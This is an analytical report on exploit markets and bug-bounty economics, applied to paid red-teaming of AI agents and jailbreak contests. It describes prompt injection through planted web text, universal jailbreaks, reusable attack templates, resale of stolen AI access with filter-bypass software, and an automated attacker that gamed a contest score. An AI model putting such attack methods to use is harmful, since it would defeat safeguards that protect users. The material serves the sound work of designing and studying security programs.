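Brokers' prices are a poor guide to what ordinary criminals spend. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studied a Russian forum where criminals traded exploits for infecting large numbers of computers. Allodi built a credible identity over about six months to gain access. The data cover July 2010 to April 2017 and include 38 packages containing 89 exploits for 57 known flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software.

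Exploits sold on their own had a median package price of $3,000 and a maximum of $8,000. Exploit kits, which are rented web servers that try several exploits on each visitor, cost a median of $400 for a few weeks' rental. Allodi estimated the price per exploit by dividing each package's price equally among its contents, so these estimates are rough. The prices are also advertised prices, since he couldn't observe the payments.

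The market had ways to deal with the problems Miller encountered. Moderators banned cheats, and most sellers used an escrow service, which holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Buyers asked for a flaw's public catalogue number so they could check what it did, which works only for flaws that are already public. In a random sample of 50 posts, Allodi found one advertised zero-day exploit and no sign that anybody had bought it.

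Half of the new exploits arrived on the forum more than 93 days after the flaw became public, although the delay shortened over the years. Java exploits lost value quickly, and a 1% increase in age was associated with a price about 1.4% lower. Exploits for Microsoft and Adobe software held their value much better.

Allodi also checked which exploits the security company Symantec had detected in large-scale attacks. Symantec had detected 66 of the 78 that had been on the market for at least a year. The odds of detection were roughly half as high for packages at twice the price, and roughly twice as high for packages whose advertisements drew twice as many replies. This suggests that criminals consider the cost of an attack and not just whether it works. It doesn't prove that high prices prevent attacks, because sellers may charge more for exploits meant for a few careful buyers.

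Allodi puts the median exploit price at about $2,000, compared with $1,000 or less for most rewards in Google's Chrome bounty at the time. But the forum's sellers offered finished exploits for known flaws, which a bounty wouldn't pay for at all. They could also sell the same exploit repeatedly, so ten sales at $2,000 would bring in $20,000, while a bounty pays once.

Later evidence suggests a thinner market for exploits. Trend Micro's *The rise and imminent fall of the n-day exploit market* reports fewer advertisements, which it attributes partly to sales moving to more private channels and to higher bounty payouts. Many sellers had switched to offering access to already compromised computers. *Dark deals* (2024) found that fraud was common on the dark web, where a seller's reputation affects the price. Expensive exploits can be hard to sell there. One seller wanted $100,000 for a Microsoft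 Office zero-day and was open to part payment plus a share of the proceeds. *Dark deals* also describes an advertisement, possibly for the same exploit, in which a seller gave a "last price" of $75,000 and said no buyer had come forward in a month.

### Whether a bounty must match a broker

A bounty can usually pay less than a broker because reporting to the maker is legal, the finder can often take public credit, and somebody will fix the flaw. In The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018), Brian Gorenc of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the makers, says that $100,000 is "small change" to a government that fires expensive missiles. But the seller can't know how a government will use the exploit.

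Selling an exploit to a broker also takes more work than reporting a bare flaw. The $500,000 contract from earlier has an expected payment of $434,000. Suppose the seller needs $150,000 worth of time to turn the flaw into a reliable exploit, and there is a 25% chance that the flaw becomes worthless before the sale. The expected profit is then about $176,000 (0.75 × $434,000 − $150,000). A bounty of $176,000 for the bare flaw, 35% of the broker's price, would be equally attractive financially. A seller who worries about legal risk, has moral objections to the sale or dislikes uncertainty would accept a smaller bounty.

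This advantage is much smaller for someone who has already built the exploit. They have spent the $150,000 either way, so the bounty would need to offer about $326,000. Public credit is worth little to someone who works anonymously, and people excluded by the bounty's rules or international sanctions can't collect it. Where a broker pays ten times the maker's price, as can happen for phones, the effort saved may also be too small to close the gap. Apple has responded by raising its top reward for a zero-click exploit, which needs no action from the victim, to $2 million before bonuses (Schneier 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*).

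A company can benefit from a bounty without outbidding every buyer. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models people who could either report a flaw or exploit it, with different amounts to gain from exploiting it. A bounty diverts those who would gain more from the reward. Suppose that of 100 capable people, 70 could get $5,000 for a flaw elsewhere, 25 could get $50,000 and five could get $1 million. A reward slightly above $50,000 would win over 95 of them. Winning over the last five, who may be the ones working for the most dangerous customers, would mean paying more than $1 million for every flaw anyone reported. In the model, a bounty improves security overall but can also lead the remaining attackers to try harder.

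A bidding war favors the broker, who may need only one working exploit, while the company has to buy every flaw that would serve the same purpose. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a simulation in which price alone did not control the market, and better tools for finding flaws reduced the attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently. This conclusion doesn't obviously favor HackerOne's own bounty business. A company competing with a broker offering $7 million may do better to spend its next $1 million on finding flaws itself than on raising its reward.

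### Attacks on AI agents as goods

There is little public evidence of paid trade in attacks on agents. Reports of Crowdfense's price list mention phones, browsers, messaging apps and enterprise software, but not AI models. Criminals do seem to sell AI services, however. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to resell access to its AI services, along with software for bypassing the safety filters. The buyers were apparently paying for a working service, much as the criminals described by Trend Micro had begun to pay for access instead of exploits.

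An attack on an agent would be awkward to sell on its own. It is usually text, so a buyer can copy it in seconds, and anyone who keeps a malicious email containing it has the whole attack. A seller could hardly promise exclusivity after the first few uses. Miller's method of demonstrating an exploit also fails for most leading models, because they run on the developer's servers. The developer may record the demonstration and learn of the attack before the buyer has paid. Testing whether the attack works 10% or 50% of the time would expose it repeatedly. These problems are smaller for open-weight models, which the buyer and seller can run on a computer with no internet connection.

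Model updates would lower the price further. An exploit with a 10% chance of failing each month lasts ten months on average. If updates raise that chance to 40%, it lasts two and a half months, and a buyer who values access by the month would pay about a quarter as much. Some attacks may last longer, since those that beat the most resistant model in the Arena often worked on other models too. But nobody appears to have published how long a typical attack works on a product that its developer keeps updating.

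Buyers with one valuable target might still pay well for a single attack. An intelligence service that wanted one document from a minister's email assistant would need the attack to work only once. Other buyers would probably prefer to subscribe to a tool that keeps producing new attacks, since the seller could keep the method private and replace attacks as they stopped working. If such subscriptions become more common, their price will be a better guide to an agent's security than the price of a single attack.

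For now, a company has little reason to base its rewards for prompt injections on brokers' prices. But it should expect to compete with brokers for flaws in the ordinary software around the model. A bug that lets an outsider run code through a coding agent, for example, can work every time and survive a change of model, which makes it much closer to what brokers already buy.

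## Who takes part and how payment rules steer them

Two programs with the same budget can collect very different attacks because participants decide where to spend their time and what to submit. Surveys and platform data show what draws people to software bounties and why they leave. The effects of particular payment rules are less well measured, but many can be inferred from what each rule makes profitable.

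### What bug hunters want

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, by Omer Akgul and colleagues, reports on two surveys of bug hunters. In the first, the researchers asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their decisions, and reduced the answers to 54 factors. In the second, 159 hunters rated the importance of each factor. The researchers also interviewed 24 people from the two surveys.

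They used the ratings to estimate a weight for each factor. If two factors have weights a and b, the chance that a hunter prefers the first is a / (a + b). Among the benefits of bug hunting, money had a weight of 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and reputation 0.048. Hunters would therefore put money above reputation about 80% of the time, but above learning only 53% of the time.

The survey suggests that money is most participants' main motive, if only narrowly. Sridhar and Ng took the low elasticities on HackerOne as a sign that it isn't, but the two findings are compatible, since someone who cares a great deal about money may still be unable to find many more bugs when the reward doubles.

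When hunters chose between programs, scope mattered most (0.156), ahead of the expected reward (0.120). Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it left them more to find. Their worst complaints were slow or missing replies (0.130) and disappointing decisions (0.120), such as a lower reward than expected. Duplicate reports ranked fifth (0.078).

Akgul and colleagues recruited many of their respondents by messaging people who had recently published bug reports, so the surveys mostly miss people who tried bug hunting and gave up. They began the work in 2019, before AI companies paid for attacks on agents. More than half of the people in the second survey spent ten hours a week or less on bounties, and about 78% of those who reported their bounty income earned under $30,000 a year from it. Few of these people do the weeks of continuous work that a program might need.

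### Why participants move on

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne up to February 2016. Bug discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a program's launch, then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a program receives about 40% as many bugs in its tenth week as in its first.

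The researchers also estimated how a hunter's expected payoff changes as they find more bugs in a program. A hunter's total earnings after k bugs grew as k^1.40, but the frequency of reaching the kth bug fell as k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k^−0.45, so it is about 35% as large at the tenth bug as at the first. Across all programs, the same calculation gives a payoff that rises slowly, as k^0.19, so hunters have a financial incentive to move between programs.

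This measure of payoff is crude because it uses total earnings so far, not the payment for the next bug, and leaves out the effort of searching. But people seem to behave as it predicts. In the simplest version of the analysis, each additional program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program that month. Older programs lost fewer reports than younger ones, perhaps because the people most likely to leave had already gone.

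Maillart and colleagues recommend that companies put more effort into recruiting new participants than into keeping successful ones. They also suggest publicizing major software updates and temporarily raising rewards when these come out. AI companies should find the second suggestion easy to follow, since they often release new models and tools, and each release gives people who have run out of ideas a reason to come back.

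### A bigger crowd or a more varied one

In the HackerOne data, the number of bugs rose with the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many bugs. This doesn't prove that adding people produces more than proportional gains, because programs with many easy bugs attract more people, and the researchers' reward records leave out anyone who searched and found nothing.

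Variety in participants' skills may matter more than the number of participants. Suppose an agent has two flaws. Each skilled persuasive writer has a 10% chance of finding the first and no chance of finding the second, while the reverse is true for each programmer. Twenty writers will find 0.88 flaws on average, while ten writers and ten programmers will find 1.30.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which compares human and automated attacks on 29 combinations of task, model and defense, gives some evidence of how much a crowd can add to its best member. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, but only three people tried all 29, and the best of them beat about 75%. The crowd also made many more attempts than any one person, so the variety of its members can't explain the whole gap.

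#### Why a few people do most of the work

A few people usually dominate bug bounties and attack competitions. Among the most productive participants in the HackerOne programs, only about 2% of those who found more than a given number of bugs in one program found more than ten times that number. The 50 most active people similarly dominated the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

Small differences in skill can grow into large differences in output. Suppose a newcomer succeeds in 1% of attempts and gives up after 50. About 61% of such newcomers will quit without a single success. A participant who has found a good template might succeed in 10% of attempts and be encouraged enough to make 2,000, for 200 successes. Matching that would take about 400 newcomers.

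Five of the interviewed bug hunters said a good reputation also helped them get invitations to private programs. According to Gray Swan's own account, Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*, the company has hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners. This is a sensible way to find talent, but Maillart and colleagues warn that a bounty run mainly as a hiring process may discourage people who don't expect a job. They also argue that hiring the best few hunters doesn't replace the crowd, because different hunters find different things.

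#### When one template fills a dataset

If one participant submits hundreds of versions of the same attack, the data can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a skilled person makes 800 attempts with one method and succeeds in 10% of them, while 20 other people make ten attempts each and together succeed in 2%. The method's overall success rate is 8.4%. If each person counts equally, the rate is 2.4%, which is a better guide to what a typical participant could do with the method.

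This affects how to read the Arena's ranking of methods. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 overlapping strategies. The top three had success rates of 4.3%, 4.1% and 4.0%, and differences that small could easily reflect who used each strategy. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have submitted many attempts using a single strategy, and they left these in because it was unclear how to remove them fairly.

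Limiting the number of attacks from each model and scenario doesn't solve the problem. Dziemian and colleagues included up to nine successful attacks from each combination, so a template that worked in 21 scenarios on nine models could in principle supply 1,701 (21 × 9 × 9) of the 2,679 attacks in their benchmark. Nothing that extreme happened in the contest, where the largest family had 63 members. Adding a limit for each participant would help, as would calculating success rates both by attempt and by person.

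#### The shrinking pool

Fredrikson thinks fewer people can now attack leading models well, partly because the work has changed. He told Kahn that in Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, people who were good at persuading chatbots could usually break even the most resistant models within about a day. Models have since become harder to break, and an attacker may now have to plant text or images where an agent will come across them.

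This is one executive's impression, and the Discord community hasn't shrunk. But Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people interested. The new Arena has training certificates, a route to paid work, and beginner challenges that stay open between contests. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

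If technical setup keeps people out, organizers can do more of it themselves. A participant could write the text of a malicious web page in a simple form, while the organizer's software puts the page online and runs the agent. Someone like the Melbourne lawyer could still compete. This would not help people who have left because their chances of winning are too low.

### How prizes affect effort

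Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If n equally skilled people compete for one prize, V, each of them puts in effort worth:

V × (n − 1) / n²

For a $10,000 prize, two people would each put in $2,500 worth of work, ten would put in $900 each, and 100 would put in $99 each. Total effort rises from $5,000 to $9,900, but nobody in the largest group works for long. A contest with many entrants and one prize therefore works well for trying many ideas briefly, but badly for attacks that need long concentration.

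Some of the most valuable attacks take a long time to develop. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on bounties for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on most or all of a set of dangerous questions. Participants said that four such attacks on an older Anthropic defense took them 27 hours on average, and that the only one against its successor took 100 hours. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that exercises with human attackers gave them anywhere from 30 minutes to two weeks. An attacker can test a familiar trick in half an hour but is very unlikely to develop a universal jailbreak in that time.

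Organizers can keep individual effort up by increasing the prize as more people join. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes an experiment in which 127 remote workers got base pay and could also win bounties for breaking particular combinations of system and task. The organizers set each bounty at $30 per person assigned to that combination, which came to $510 for most combinations because they had 17 people. If one person wins the whole bounty, the lottery model predicts about $28 of effort from each worker, and this barely changes as the group grows. If the bounty were fixed at $510, the model predicts that 100 people would put in only about $5 each.

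### What each payment rule encourages

| Payment rule | What it encourages | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay for each valid finding | Small changes to attacks that already work | Payments rise, but the number of different methods doesn't |
| Payment to the first finder only | Fast reporting, secrecy, less crowded targets | Good participants leave after several duplicates |
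| Leaderboard of total successes | Weak targets and reusable templates | Leaders reach the maximum score, or hardly anyone attacks the strongest models |
| Speed prize | Rough attacks and tricks prepared in advance | Many winning attacks fail when organizers rerun them |
| Bonus for novelty or breadth | Long work on general methods | Nobody claims the bonus, or disputes about it drag on |

#### Equal pay and payment to the first finder

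Suppose a program pays $100 for every working attack. A participant who already has one can reword it in ten minutes, and half of the rewordings work, so rewording earns $300 an hour. Looking for a different method takes 20 hours and succeeds a quarter of the time, so it earns $1.25 an hour. The program would have to pay 240 times as much for a new method to make the two equally profitable. No realistic bonus is that large, so a program that pays for each finding has to pay little or nothing for rewordings if it wants new methods.

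Paying only the first finder avoids paying twice for the same flaw, but it makes participants' income less predictable. If four people find the same flaw and are equally likely to be first, each has a 25% chance of a $4,000 reward. Splitting the reward would give each of them $1,000. The average is the same, but people who need a steady income will usually prefer the split.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) set out rules for a contest to fool image-recognition software. Teams that broke the same defense in the same week would share the prize, so being a day late would matter much less, though a team that was a week late would still win nothing. But one person could collect a larger share by entering as two teams or tipping off a friend, so organizers would need to check identities and look for suspiciously similar attacks.

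In a public challenge, Anthropic promised $10,000 to the first participant to pass eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and that Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams. The posted rules required it to pay at most $30,000. Anthropic apparently thought later successes were worth paying for too, but participants couldn't have counted on this when deciding how long to keep trying.

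#### Leaderboards and speed prizes

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the Agent Red Teaming Challenge awarded prizes for the total number of breaks, for reaching certain numbers of breaks, for speed and for first breaks. The challenge also had several leaderboards, meant to encourage different strategies and skill levels.

The main leaderboard seems to have counted each combination of model and scenario only once, so participants could raise their scores by reusing an attack template on new targets, but not by rewording an attack that had already worked. One of the five people who tied at 924 breaks told Croft he had a general approach that usually worked on every model. In one scenario it failed on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he spent hours adjusting the wording. He then started again with a different method and succeeded within ten minutes. He had little reason to look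 for that method until his usual approach failed.

Organizers could encourage participants to attack harder targets by giving more points for those that few people have broken. At the Arena's success rates, an average participant would need about 200 attempts for each success on Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a success on either model earns one point, anyone trying to climb the leaderboard should attack Gemini until it has no points left to win.

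A speed prize can lower the quality of the attacks. Wyatt Walls, another successful participant, called the contest "a race" and said his prompts were "not best practice". An attack that works 20% of the time needs five tries on average, which may take only a few minutes, so someone in a hurry has no reason to spend an hour making it reliable. A real attacker who gets only one chance would have a reason to spend that hour. If organizers want reliable attacks, they can rerun each one and base part of the score on how often it works.

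#### A prize for the shortest attack

To encourage innovation, the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and participants could take the prize from each other by finding a shorter one. Each successful attack also scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The seven best participants shared another $14,600, of which $8,000 went to the winner.

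The rule gave people a reason to return to challenges they had already beaten, since they could keep improving on the record. But once somebody has a working attack, the easiest way to shorten it is often to delete words, which teaches the organizer little. The rule also discourages attacks that need length. The participant with the general approach told Croft that long prompts made jailbreaks much easier. One of his prompts was 4,225 words long and would probably have scored below zero under this rule. Short attacks are useful to real attackers when space is limited, as in the title of a calendar event, but a web page has room for thousands of words.

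A scoring rule can mislead even when participants are honest. The same researchers trained an automated attacker that could choose both a target text and the prompt meant to make a model produce it. Language models tend to continue repetition, so the attacker scored well by repeating a string many times, which revealed almost nothing about the defense.

#### Anthropic's reward for universal jailbreaks

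Anthropic has increasingly rewarded breadth. Its *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of the defense, so one top reward spread over those hours would have come to at most about $5 an hour. A later program offered up to $25,000, and the maximum then rose to $35,000.

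Along with the last increase, Cunningham and colleagues raised the rewards for universal attacks and cut them for attacks that answered fewer of the eight target questions. They also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer that had at least 75% of the detail an unprotected model would give. If the multipliers compound, eight such answers would add 48%. This bonus discourages participants from stopping once an attack barely passes.

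A wide gap between the rewards for narrow and universal attacks gives people a reason to delay reporting the narrow ones. Suppose a narrow attack pays $10,000, a universal one pays $25,000, and the company will block the narrow attack as soon as it learns of it. A participant who has the narrow attack gains by holding it back if the chance of making it universal is above 40%. If the rewards change to $5,000 and $35,000, a chance above 14% is enough. Only the $25,000 and $35,000 maximums in this example are Anthropic's. The company could avoid most of this delay by paying for the narrow attack at once and promising the difference if the same person later makes it universal.

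Under the new rules, participants found five serious attacks on one version of the defense in about 569,000 queries, and none was universal. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the unclaimed top reward was poor evidence that none existed. Anthropic had changed the defense and the rules at the same time, so we can't tell from the results whether the new rewards produced better attacks.

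The program also created an unintended reward by originally giving participants credits for using Anthropic's models, which some people could spend on other work. Anthropic replaced the credits with access to one model, partly to prevent misuse. When it counted attack attempts, it left out users whose queries the defense refused 5% of the time or less, since they might not have been attacking. Other programs that offer free access may greatly overstate how much testing they have had unless they make a similar check.

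### Withheld findings and sharing

Repeated contests give participants another reason to hold attacks back. Someone who finds a powerful attack template two days before a contest ends may earn more by saving it for the next round, when it will work on new scenarios while rivals are still experimenting. A standing bounty between rounds would reduce this incentive. Organizers could also replay old attacks in each new round and pay the original finder a small amount for every new model the attack breaks.

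Two of the hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they might not report a possible bug if they feared a dispute about scope. Another said that exploiting bugs becomes more tempting after frustrating experiences with programs. Programs could lose fewer reports by giving participants a quick, informal answer about scope before they write a full report. Examples of past decisions would help too. Anthropic found that submissions improved after it gave participants test questions and the scoring guides for them.

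Participants also share information, even though they compete. Of the 24 interviewees, 22 said that bug hunters often do this, and 18 learned from published reports. Gray Swan encourages people to share tactics and form teams on Discord. Sharing helps newcomers, but it can also lead many people to try the same trick, so their attacks may be less varied than the size of the crowd suggests.

Banning discussion would be hard to enforce and would remove one of the main reasons people take part. It would be better to let teams register and split their rewards, and ask everyone where an idea came from without paying them less for an honest answer. Organizers of the 2018 image contest planned to publish all attacks at the end of each week so that everyone could learn from them. That is riskier for agents in public use because the attacks may keep working for months. For these agents, organizers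 could instead publish a general description of each new method after paying for it.

### Late payment and legal risk

Late payment does more harm when income is uncertain. Five interviewees judged a program's responsiveness by how long it took to pay, and four said they could accept delays if the company kept them informed. One complained that programs sometimes ask for more information, fix the bug in the meantime, and then lower its severity and stop replying.

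Companies should therefore pay when they confirm a finding rather than waiting until they fix the flaw. This is especially important for agents, whose flaws may never be fully fixed. A company that needs longer to judge the severity could pay the minimum reward immediately and the rest by a published date. Akgul and colleagues also suggest that bounty platforms consider insurance, which would pay participants when a company rejects the result of mediation.

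Fear of legal action keeps some people away. A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against participants who follow its rules. Sixteen interviewees thought programs without one were risky, and six wouldn't consider joining them. Eight remembered companies taking action against hunters. Yet in the second survey, legal threats ranked second to last among the challenges. People who worry about being sued may avoid the companies that might sue them, which would explain both results.

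A safe harbor for an agent program needs to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because attacks look like abuse to automated monitoring. The company should promise not to suspend participants' accounts for permitted tests, and give them marked test accounts where possible. It can't make promises for others, so if a participant's test makes an agent break into another firm's website, that firm may still sue. So might a stranger whose agent reads text that the participant planted. The rules should list the outside services participants may use, and the company should provide imitations of the rest. A contest in a closed sandbox avoids most of these problems, which may help it attract cautious people who would never attack a live product.

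## Handling duplicate reports and learning from them

Suppose a participant is deciding whether to look for a flaw that carries a $10,000 reward. They have a 20% chance of finding it, and any find has a 40% chance of being a duplicate. If the program pays only the first finder, the search is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $1,200, before the cost of the participant's time. Without the risk of duplicates, it would be worth $2,000. If the search would take $1,500 worth of their time, the risk of duplicates is enough to make them skip it.

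A 40% duplicate rate is high compared with established software programs. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, counted 3,905 duplicates among 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. At that 15% rate, the same search would be worth about $1,700. The rate for Firefox was 21%. Nobody appears to have published a duplicate rate for an agent bounty.

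### Why paying only the first finder encourages haste

Now suppose the participant has a working attack and wants ten more days to find out which other parts of the agent it affects. If there is a 5% chance each day that a rival reports the same flaw, the chance that no rival reports it in ten days is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Waiting therefore costs about $4,000 on average. A bonus for a thorough report would have to be at least 67% of the reward to make up for that risk, and more to pay for the extra work.

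Long searches have the same problem. With the same rival, a 20-day search has only a 36% chance of ending before someone else reports the flaw. If the flaw is obscure and the daily risk is 0.5%, the chance rises to 90%, so a long search makes sense again. But participants have to guess which flaws are obscure, and newcomers will probably guess badly. A company could help by publishing which areas receive the most duplicates.

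### Four ways to treat duplicates

The table uses the same example, in which 40% of finds are duplicates.

| Payment for duplicates | Average value of a search | Company's cost per distinct flaw | Gain from reporting again under a second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 | $10,000 | None |
| Equal share of one reward | $1,200 | $10,000 | A larger share, if other people also report the flaw |
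| 20% of the reward | $1,360 | $11,333 | $2,000 |
| Full reward | $2,000 | $16,667 | $10,000 |

Participants earn more under the last two rules only because the company spends more. The company could also raise the value of a search to $1,360 by paying first finders $11,333 and everyone else nothing. So the case for paying for duplicates depends on how it changes people's behavior.

Paying every duplicate report in full removes the reason to hurry, but it is easy to abuse. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a study of software flaws, notes that participants sometimes submit the same flaw under several aliases. Someone who tipped off four friends could turn a $10,000 bounty into $50,000.

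Sharing the reward reduces haste without costing the program more. Suppose everyone who reports the flaw within two weeks of the first report gets an equal share, and one rival has the same 5% daily chance. A participant who reports today can expect about $7,400, and one who waits ten days about $6,500. The delay costs about $1,000 instead of $4,000, because a rival who reports first takes only half the reward. Paying 20% for duplicates reduces haste much less, since the same delay would still cost about $3,200.

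Some platforms penalize duplicate reports. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, HackerOne lowers a participant's reputation score for submitting them. In the paper's model, such penalties make participants spend more time checking reports and less time searching. This can hurt a company that relies on outsiders to find its flaws, especially if duplicates are rare or cheap to process. Handling duplicates more efficiently usually helps the company, as long as the technology for doing so isn't too expensive.

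The model treats duplicate and invalid reports the same way, which probably makes penalties look better than they are. Participants can test whether an attack works, but they can't see the private list of other people's reports. The company also learns from a duplicate that more than one person can find the flaw.

A standing bounty could reasonably pay the first finder in full and give later finders a small fixed amount, perhaps $200, if their reports add something useful, such as by showing that the attack also works on a newer model. A timed competition could share rewards among people who report the same flaw within a short window. Both rules need identity checks. They also need a closing date, because an agent flaw may never be completely fixed and duplicates could otherwise keep arriving for years.

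The company saves money whenever it calls a report a duplicate, so participants have reason to be suspicious. The company could show them the original report's date and a short summary with sensitive details removed.

### How often people find the same software flaw

Herr and colleagues examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that 340 of them (12.7%) had at least one independent duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was 3.5% (two of 57).

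The OpenSSL figure is probably too low because the project's records are incomplete. Heartbleed, for example, a serious flaw in the library, went unnoticed for about two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

Duplicate reports often arrive soon after the first. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries within a year came in about the first month. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscovered flaws took more than six months to be found again. This is partly because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is available. But Atefi and colleagues found that rediscoveries also declined over time among flaws that were still unpatched. They suggest that a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

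Their data also show why a duplicate rate is hard to interpret on its own.

| | Chromium, public releases | Chromium, test releases | Firefox, public releases | Firefox, test releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found again | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outside participants reporting flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to repair | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Rediscovery rates adjusted for repair time support the researchers' conclusion that flaws in public releases are harder to find than those in test releases, probably because people catch many of the easy ones during testing. The first row alone suggests the opposite for Chromium, but far fewer outsiders reported flaws in its test releases, and Google repaired those flaws much faster, leaving less time for a second report. Dividing Chromium's rediscovery rate by the average repair time gives about 0.34% a day for test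 releases and 0.11% for public ones. For Firefox the two daily rates are nearly equal, although fewer people reported flaws in the test releases. This adjustment is crude because rediscoveries are concentrated in the first few days.

#### The RAND study

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, estimated a much lower rate. It used a private research group's data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. For a given stock of such flaws, it estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the figure was below 1% for the first 90 days. CyberScoop reports that it reached 40% after 14 years, the longest period the data allowed.

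Much of the difference probably arises because the flaws in the RAND study were harder to find. Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows* says the group had supplied exploits to nation-state actors. It presumably kept flaws that were useful for spying and hard for others to find, while reports to a browser maker include many easier ones. Outsiders also had longer to find the flaws in the RAND study, because nobody had patched them. That should have raised the rate, so the difference in difficulty may be even larger than it appears from the figures.

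Neither kind of study can count people who found a flaw and kept quiet. A criminal who secretly uses a flaw won't appear in Google's reports, and will appear in RAND's figures only if the flaw becomes public. All these rates may therefore understate how often an attacker finds a flaw that somebody else already knows about.

#### Differences in counting

Herr and colleagues found a higher rediscovery rate for Chrome than Atefi and colleagues found for its public releases, but Herr's team studied different years and only serious flaws. The effect of severity on rediscovery is unclear. Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws had relatively high rediscovery rates in both browsers, possibly because larger rewards attract more people. But in figures that the bounty platform Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, the rate was lower for the most severe flaws (16.9%) than for the next level down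 (28.1%).

The share of flaws with a duplicate also differs from the share of reports that are duplicates. One flaw in Herr and colleagues' data had 11 duplicates. If a program received reports of ten flaws, one with 11 duplicates and the rest with none, the rediscovery rate would be 10%, but 11 of the 21 reports (52%) would be duplicates. The share of duplicate reports is more useful to a participant estimating the chance of payment, while the rediscovery rate is more useful to a company estimating how many of its flaws are easy to find.

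Data cleaning also affects the measured rates. In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues counted some reports that Google's automated testing had generated, as well as repeat reports from the same person. Their corrections lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

Despite these problems, duplicates help a company decide which flaw to repair first. If two people independently report the same attack on an agent within a week, an attacker may well find it too. The company should usually deal with it before an equally harmful attack that only one person has found.

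### Estimating how many flaws remain

Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws nobody has reported, through a method from ecology called capture-recapture. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one group of participants finds 40 flaws in an agent and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first group found 12 of the second group's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there must be 100 in total:

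40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two groups found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on how many flaws both groups found. With eight in common, the estimated total would be 150, and with 16 it would be 75.

The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that one group's findings don't influence the other's. Both assumptions are probably false. People learn from the same tutorials, use the same AI tools and try the same tricks first, so the two groups' findings will overlap more than they would by chance.

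For example, suppose the agent really has 150 flaws, of which 50 are easy to find and 100 are hard. The first group finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 40. The second finds 36% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones, for a total of 30. On average, the two groups will have 12 flaws in common, 10.8 easy and 1.2 hard. The formula again gives 100, which is 50 too few, and most of the flaws it misses are hard to find.

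Public write-ups make this worse by drawing the second group toward flaws that the first has already found. If the second group still finds 30 flaws but 18 of them duplicate the first group's, the estimate falls to 67. Herr and colleagues doubt that the duplicates in their own data were fully independent, because researchers watch one another's work. For example, when well-known researchers published several flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, others could see that it was a good place to look for more.

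Other problems push the estimate up. If one group consists of programmers and the other of persuasive writers, their findings may overlap little even if together they have found most of the flaws. Refusing to pay for duplicates can have the same effect, because people may not report flaws they suspect are already known. If the second group leaves out four of the 12 shared flaws, it will submit 26 reports, eight of them shared, and the company will estimate a total of 130 flaws.

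A company that wants a useful estimate should therefore run a separate exercise. It could invite two groups with similar mixes of skills, give them the same unchanged version of the agent, and keep them from sharing results until both have finished. It should pay each group for everything it finds, including flaws the other group also found. Even then, the company should treat the result as a rough minimum for what similar people could find with more time.

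### What counts as the same flaw in an agent

All of these calculations require a rule for deciding when two attacks exploit the same flaw. For an agent, the company could compare the attacks' exact text, their templates, the weaknesses they exploit, or the repairs that would stop them.

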